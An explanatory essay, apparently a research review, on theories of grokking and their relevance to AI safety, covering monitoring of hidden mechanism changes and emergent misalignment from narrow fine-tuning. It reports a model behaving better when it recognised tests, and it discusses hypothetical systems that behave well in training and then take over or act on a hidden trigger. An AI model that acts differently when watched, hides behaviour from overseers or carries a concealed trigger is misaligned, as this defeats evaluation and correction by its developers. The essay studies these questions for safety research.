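As the chance of getting a single token right rises from 50% to 80%, the score on whole answers rises by only 11 points. It rises by another 80 points as that chance goes from 80% to 99%. The loss per token falls throughout, and the model doesn't change suddenly.

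For modular addition, the objection applies to the abruptness of the rise in test accuracy but not to its delay. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures showed that a slowly growing circuit can produce an abrupt rise in accuracy. But a threshold does not explain the delay, because researchers measure training and test accuracy the same way, and test loss, which has no threshold, also improves late.

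The objection applies more strongly to delayed robustness. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attack may leave an image unchanged. Suppose that every image starts at the boundary between two answers and its distance from the boundary grows by 0.01 every 1,000 steps. Ordinary accuracy reaches 100% almost at once, accuracy at ε = 0.03 jumps after 3,000 steps, and accuracy at ε = 0.06 jumps after 6,000. In this example, the delay comes entirely from the choice of ε. This can't fully explain the results of Humayun and colleagues, because local complexity has no such threshold and rises before it falls. But it makes the length of the delay hard to compare with the delay in modular addition.

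The objection most weakens the evidence from the jumps in Li and colleagues' groups of questions, because the rule for sorting the questions can make any steady improvement look like a jump. A curve of accuracy across all the questions, or of the probability that the model assigns to each correct answer, would be better evidence of a sudden change.

Muckatira and colleagues also checked the difference between the log-probabilities of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, a measure without a threshold. For most patterns, it generally rose over the same steps as accuracy. For determiners and nouns, it went from −1.61 at step 300 to −0.82, 0.23 and 0.57 at the next three checkpoints, while accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, 70% and 72%. The improvement was clearly not created by the choice of accuracy as the measure. The length of the lag still depends on the threshold and on how steep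 the curves are. If accuracy on exposed pairs is 5 points ahead and both curves rise by 1 point per 100 steps, that small gap produces a lag of 500 steps.

### In-context learning that fades

Varma and colleagues also applied their theory to the opposite change, in which a network loses a general ability as training continues. A transformer can answer from examples in its input (in-context learning) or from associations stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Suppose the input pairs oak with 7 and elm with 2, and the transformer must then give the number for elm. With in-context learning, it finds the earlier mention of elm and copies the 2, which also works for pairings that never occurred in training. With in-weights learning, it outputs whichever number usually went with elm in training.

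Attention heads called induction heads can do this copying. Varma and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2023), who found that in-context learning from induction heads stayed strong when they trained with weight decay but later gave way to in-weights learning when they trained without it.

Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains the difference. Copying from the input is a general method that needs the same circuit however many associations the training data contain, whereas each stored association requires additional parameter norm. With a large enough dataset, weight decay should therefore favour in-context learning. They did not test this hypothesis.

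The hypothesis explains the effect of weight decay better than it explains the fading. In grokking, the network memorises first and learns the general method later, but here the general method comes first. In ungrokking, weight decay drives the network away from the general method, whereas here the network loses it only without weight decay. A preference for small norms cannot explain why in-context learning disappears when weight decay is absent.

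Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent by itself slightly favours generalising circuits. But when Singh and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, the networks shifted from in-context learning towards stored associations. Either a stronger effect outweighed the bias, perhaps because stored associations gave a lower training loss, or the bias does not favour in-context learning in this task.

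Two experiments would test the hypothesis more directly. One would train networks that use only one of the two methods and compare the norms they need to produce equally large logits, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. The other would vary the number of associations. With very few associations, storing the answers should take less norm than copying them from the input, so weight decay should make in-context learning fade faster instead of preserving it.

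## What explanations of grokking offer AI safety

Some AI safety researchers took an interest in grokking early on, although it had appeared only in small networks on artificial tasks. Varma gave Filan two reasons why someone working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, could have cared about it in 2021. The first was that a network seemed to behave normally and then suddenly generalised in a very different way, which resembles something researchers fear from advanced AI. The second was that grokking was a confusing fact about deep learning, and explaining it might reveal which programs training tends to find. Varma called the resemblance superficial and was drawn by the second reason.

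### How far the resemblance goes

In Filan's scenario, a network "plays nice" and then suddenly realises that it should take over the world. Its training loss would not reveal the change if both kinds of behaviour scored equally well in training. Grokking shows that such a hidden change in mechanism is possible. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, the network moved from one mechanism to another over thousands of steps while its training accuracy stayed at 100%.

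The rest of the comparison is weaker. A network that hasn't yet grokked fails on unseen inputs from the start, so it does not look trustworthy. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that its test loss is significantly worse than random guessing. The system in Filan's scenario, by contrast, would pass its tests first and misbehave later. Ungrokking is a closer match, since a network with perfect training accuracy gets worse on everything else. But it happens only after someone removes most of the training data, and an ordinary test reveals it at once.

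Modular addition also has a known right answer for every pair of numbers, and 30% of the table is enough for the network to find the rule. Training data may not determine a model's goals in the same way. Varma's example was a system trained to predict the next frame of a video, when the system's owner wants to know whether a house is safe. If someone has tampered with the camera, the correct prediction is a frame that looks normal. The system could predict that frame perfectly while its internal activity contained the information that the house was unsafe. More training on the same task would not make it report the danger.

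A held-out test may also fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved most ethically when it did. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to recognising tests from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that removing such a pattern could itself cause some misbehaviour, though it doubts that this happened here. This problem doesn't arise in grokking experiments, because a network that adds numbers behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

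### Early warning

If a slow internal change precedes a sudden change in behaviour, developers could in principle monitor the internal change to anticipate the behavioural one. Filan asked Nanda whether his progress measures could serve this purpose. Nanda conceded that his team had to understand the finished circuit before it could define the measures, and that it had no threshold above which a measure would indicate that the change was close.

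He had tried a cruder method that did not require knowing the circuit. He put all the network's logits at each checkpoint into one long list, found the two directions in which these lists varied most during training, and extrapolated the network's path along them. He recalled that at epoch 8,000 the method predicted grokking at epoch 11,000, and that the network grokked at about 10,500. But the method worked only when he calculated the two directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict, and failed when he used only the data available at epoch 8,000.

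Some later measures don't require identifying the circuit, such as Truong and colleagues' law for the length of the delay and the local complexity that Humayun and colleagues tracked in image networks. But the researchers in these experiments already knew which improvement to look for. A safety team would also need to know what kind of change was coming, which it couldn't learn from either measure.

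False alarms are another difficulty. Nanda suspects that circuits in general form in fairly sudden steps. If so, a large model would go through a great many such changes, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose that one change in a hundred is dangerous, and that a measure rises before 90% of the dangerous changes and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be followed by a dangerous change.

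A monitor that looks only for an expected circuit can also miss a change in behaviour. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studies transformers that combine stored facts, describes "fake grokking", in which test behaviour improves late although the expected circuit does not form. The study did not search exhaustively for the conditions that cause this, because runs often took more than a million steps.

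Nanda proposes getting round the first objection by rehearsing. Researchers would train a small model on a simplified version of a worrying ability, reverse-engineer it, and look for the same mechanism in the large model. His best evidence that this can work is induction heads, which copy from earlier in the input. His former team at Anthropic first found them in two-layer models and then in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The clock and pizza networks are a reason to doubt the approach, because even small transformers trained on the same sums can use different methods. Rehearsal would also be limited to abilities that someone had thought of in advance.

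### Predicting how a model will generalise

Varma's second reason for studying grokking is more promising. Speaking to Filan, he roughly distinguished mechanistic interpretability, which examines the workings of a particular network, from the science of deep learning, which studies what a given training process tends to produce from a given dataset. Understanding this well would help developers predict how a model will behave in situations they have not tested.

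Emergent misalignment is a natural test of such a theory in language models. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets, including bad medical and risky financial advice, has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention a survey, taken before the discovery was published, which showed that experts found it highly unexpected.

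The puzzle has the same form as grokking. A model can fit a set of bad medical advice by giving harmful answers in general or only on medical questions, and the training examples don't distinguish the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) credits Soligo and colleagues (2026), a team that included Nanda, with using measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one.

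The argument of Varma and colleagues suggests why a model trained to give bad medical advice might also give bad advice on other topics. To give bad advice only about medicine, the model must change its answers and also make the change depend on the topic. That dependence presumably requires extra weight norm, which the general solution doesn't need. When both solutions fit the training data, training favors the one with the smaller norm.

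However, only part of the grokking theory applies here. A memorising circuit needs a larger parameter norm with every example it stores, whereas "only on medical questions" is a single condition that needs about the same norm for 100 examples as for 10,000, so there is no reason to expect a critical dataset size. The order of learning also differs. Grokking is delayed because training reaches the efficient solution late, but here training reaches the general solution easily.

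Weight decay probably also matters much less in fine-tuning. In a typical grokking run, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, it shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, it would shrink them by only about 0.01% over 1,000 steps, far too little to replace one solution with another. If efficiency decides the outcome, it must work some other way, perhaps because gradient descent starts from the original model and first reaches the solution that requires the smallest change.

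The most important difference for safety is that the efficient circuit in modular addition is the one the experimenters want, while in emergent misalignment the harmful solution seems to be the more efficient one. We therefore can't assume that a network will behave well because it tends to learn efficient circuits.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to steer training away from the general solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted or cycled. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss behaved better on general questions. A large difference would have pointed to a second, less harmful solution. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they collected more answers per question. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased steadily as the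 training loss fell.

These results fit the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, but they are not a strong test of it. Changing the learning-rate schedule does not specifically push the model to confine its bad advice to finance, and the team tried this on only one dataset.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits the efficiency account less well. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. An efficient rule of giving bad answers can't explain the misalignment from upvoted answers, since those were presumably mostly good. They suggest that fine-tuning can also overwrite a model's earlier safety training, a form of catastrophic forgetting. Some of the misalignment may therefore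 be a loss of old behaviour, and efficiency would be relevant only to the rest.

A rival account comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that a prompt draws more harmful answers after fine-tuning if it resembles the fine-tuning data to begin with. To measure the resemblance, they ran each prompt x through the model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal activity h(x) at a middle layer. The distance is

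$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar{h}\big)$$

where h̄ is the average activity over the fine-tuning prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction.

They tested 822 prompts, chosen from a sample of 2,000 real user prompts because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and how harmful the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harm. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

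The figure overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. The team sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The team also reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the effect. For insecure code, there was no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

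Distance matters a good deal, though it should hardly matter if the models had learned to answer harmfully everywhere. The models therefore seem to end up between the narrow solution and the fully general one. The efficiency explanation of grokking assumes two families of circuits with nothing useful in between, so it would need changing before it could predict how far misalignment spreads.

Mingxuan Li and colleagues also found that different datasets do not lead to one common solution. Earlier researchers had extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model, a pattern of activity that makes that model's answers more harmful when added and less harmful when removed, and had found these directions to be very similar. Medical and financial advice did produce similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was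 −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned.

Even the format of the data matters. The team rewrote medical advice as code-completion exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and did something similar with a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

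The two accounts can both be right. Distance predicts where misalignment will appear but doesn't explain why training fails to confine it to the original topic, as efficiency is meant to. Researchers could test the efficiency account by training a narrow and a general solution on each format of the medical data and comparing the norms they need for equally confident answers. If efficiency drives the spread, the general solution should have a smaller advantage in the code format, where misalignment spreads less. A correct prediction made before the fine-tuning runs would support the theory in language models, as ungrokking did in modular addition.

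### Shaping training

If efficiency determines what a network learns, developers might change the training data or the regularisation so that the behaviour they want becomes the efficient one. According to the theory, they can discourage a network from memorising answers by training it on plenty of examples. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, might memorise a few hundred refusals instead of learning when to refuse. Whether that happens depends on whether the training set exceeds a critical size, which nobody can yet calculate even for modular addition.

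The advice does not extend to a model with the wrong goal. Suppose one system always follows its instructions, and another follows them except when it meets a rare trigger that never occurs in training. Both answer every training example correctly, so adding more examples of the same kind does not increase the parameter norm either one needs. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the second system is not a memorising circuit. Efficiency still gives some reason for hope, because the exception should require extra norm, which weight decay should penalise. In emergent misalignment, the same argument works against the developers, because the safer behaviour is the one that contains the exception.

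Developers could instead add examples that rule out the unwanted solution, such as good advice on other topics alongside the bad medical advice. A model that gave harmful answers to everything would then get those examples wrong. This may well work, but because it changes which solutions fit the data, a theory of efficiency isn't needed to explain it.

Stronger weight decay would not help if the efficient solution is the harmful one, because the model would probably reach it sooner. A different penalty, such as L1, can change which solution is more efficient, but choosing a penalty for this purpose requires knowing how each solution is built.

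*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* gives little support to the hope that training a model well past the point where it fits its data would give it sounder reasoning. In its experiments, transformers used identical reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. The long extra training only connected memorised facts to a circuit that had already formed, and the resulting ability transferred poorly to new facts. When the training data contained enough examples of combined facts, a model whose training stopped once it fitted them did just as well. Training until a network groks may still be worthwhile where such examples are scarce.

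Researchers can also act on the mechanism itself. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. During fine-tuning, they removed the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts, so the model could not use them to fit the examples, however efficient the harmful solution was. This method requires finding the right concepts first, but that may be easier than measuring the norms of two competing circuits in a large model.

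### Doubts about the returns

Soon after the efficiency paper came out, Shah wrote that the work had taken longer than the team expected and had been less useful for alignment than they had hoped. The limited usefulness did not surprise him much. From the start, the team had expected the science of deep learning either to be useful through occasional big successes or to need a lot of progress before it could help with practical proposals.

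On that view, one disappointing project is weak evidence against the approach. If one project in ten succeeds, any single project will probably fail even when the approach is sound. But one could excuse almost any run of failures this way, which makes the approach hard to judge from its results.

Varma argued that companies neglect this research because it is risky and does not steadily lower a large model's loss. Filan saw no obvious reason why people concerned with safety should care less about steady progress than people who want to maximise profit. Varma answered that safety benefits from several uncorrelated bets, but admitted that companies probably do too, and guessed that exploratory work is for some reason harder to fund there. Filan suggested that a company can more easily hire people to install processors than to do original science, and Varma agreed that far fewer people could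 do such science well. The exchange shows that companies may be doing too little of this research for their own purposes, but not that it is a good use of safety researchers' time.

Better theories of training could also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. Nanda told AXRP that this was by far his strongest guess for how his own work might harm the world. He also said it would not surprise him if progress in the science of deep learning made an AI catastrophe more likely. He gave the example of S4, a design meant to compete with the transformer. The S4 paper compared the design at length with induction heads, which Nanda thought might have inspired it. He considered it plausible that research on scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow, had done more harm than good.

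Grokking research gives some grounds for the worry. Some of its most directly usable products so far, such as Grokfast and ⊥Grad, make networks generalise sooner. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, discusses monitoring grokking in its section on more efficient training. In the same section, it reports that Sergeev and Kotelnikov (2025) located the most influential attention heads in a model and improved its understanding by fine-tuning only 0.01% of its parameters. But a method that speeds up grokking may do little for a language model, which may have no long memorising phase to shorten.

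Varma thought the harm would probably be limited. He found it plausible that companies would advance towards human-level AI about as fast as they could, whatever safety researchers published, and that developers would then recognise the danger, coordinate a slowdown or a pause, and use their existing systems to work on alignment. In that case, research on interpretability or deep learning would not speed up the initial advance by much, since companies would adopt whatever they needed anyway. He was very uncertain about this, and sympathised with the view that researchers worried about safety should do such work in secret.

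Nanda would publish more freely. He was very concerned about research closely tied to improving the most advanced models, but more relaxed about work on small models or general insights. He thought a general understanding of deep learning should help both safety and capabilities, whereas fixing particular faults in large language models mainly makes them more capable. By that standard, a theory of modular addition is among the safer things to publish because it is far removed from the most advanced models, which is also much of why it is hard to use.

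### Pragmatic interpretability and singular learning theory

Nanda now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which in 2025 gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team was disappointed that ambitious reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, had achieved so little, and it wants research that produces useful results within about ten years. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he argues for research that serves a concrete safety goal and can be tested on today's models. Google DeepMind calls such a test a proxy task, and one of its examples is stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

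The Google DeepMind team accepts a correct, falsifiable prediction as a test of understanding, provided that the understanding serves a safety goal. Varma and colleagues made several such predictions about grokking. But they worked with toy models, which the team does not consider promising by default because it is too easy to study quirks that will not appear in advanced systems. The team holds such projects to a higher standard, and compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

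One reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. The reader argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin could not have justified their work by its effects within ten years. Google DeepMind had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be true. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they think some part of the field should pursue it. They expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because many of them enjoy it most.

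The strength of the reader's case depends partly on what advanced AI will look like. If it resembles today's language models, experiments on those models are more direct. If it is built very differently, a general theory of training could stay useful longer than findings about any one design. Google DeepMind accepts this too, but replies that it is hard to know which findings will transfer.

The most developed successor in basic science is singular learning theory. It concerns Bayesian inference, which weights every possible setting of a network by how well it explains the data. For a large number of examples n, the settings that dominate are those in the region with the lowest value of

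$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where L is the lowest loss per example in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and is smaller when more of the neighbouring settings do almost as well.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 20, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 100. The simple solution dominates up to about 91,000 examples, and the complicated one dominates after that, because the benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n.

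Filan saw a similarity to circuit efficiency, since both theories trade off some notion of complexity against fit. Both favor the less complex of two solutions that fit the training data equally well. But he also called the similarity rather superficial. Networks don't learn by Bayesian inference, and the simplest transitions in singular learning theory occur as the amount of data grows, while grokking occurs with more training steps. Varma said he knew too little about singular learning theory to compare the two. Because λ depends on the shape of the loss and not on the size of the weights, it might provide the measure of efficiency that Varma and colleagues lack for networks that grok without weight decay.

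Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, uses this theory in what it calls developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. In a comment on its founding announcement, a reader asked people who speak of a "phase transition" to make clear whether they mean only an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. The same request applies to grokking, because an S-shaped curve can come from a circuit with two parts, a faint signal among noise or a threshold in the metric. Anyone trying to prevent a dangerous change would need to respond differently to each.

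Timaeus says that by the end of 2024 it had confirmed key predictions of singular learning theory and applied methods derived from it to models with billions of parameters. Timaeus wants to explain how training data produce a model's behaviour, which is close to what Varma hoped to learn from grokking. For 2025 it planned to focus on techniques that could make current and near-future models safer. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a method from singular learning theory, however complex, that verifiably worked on an important task.
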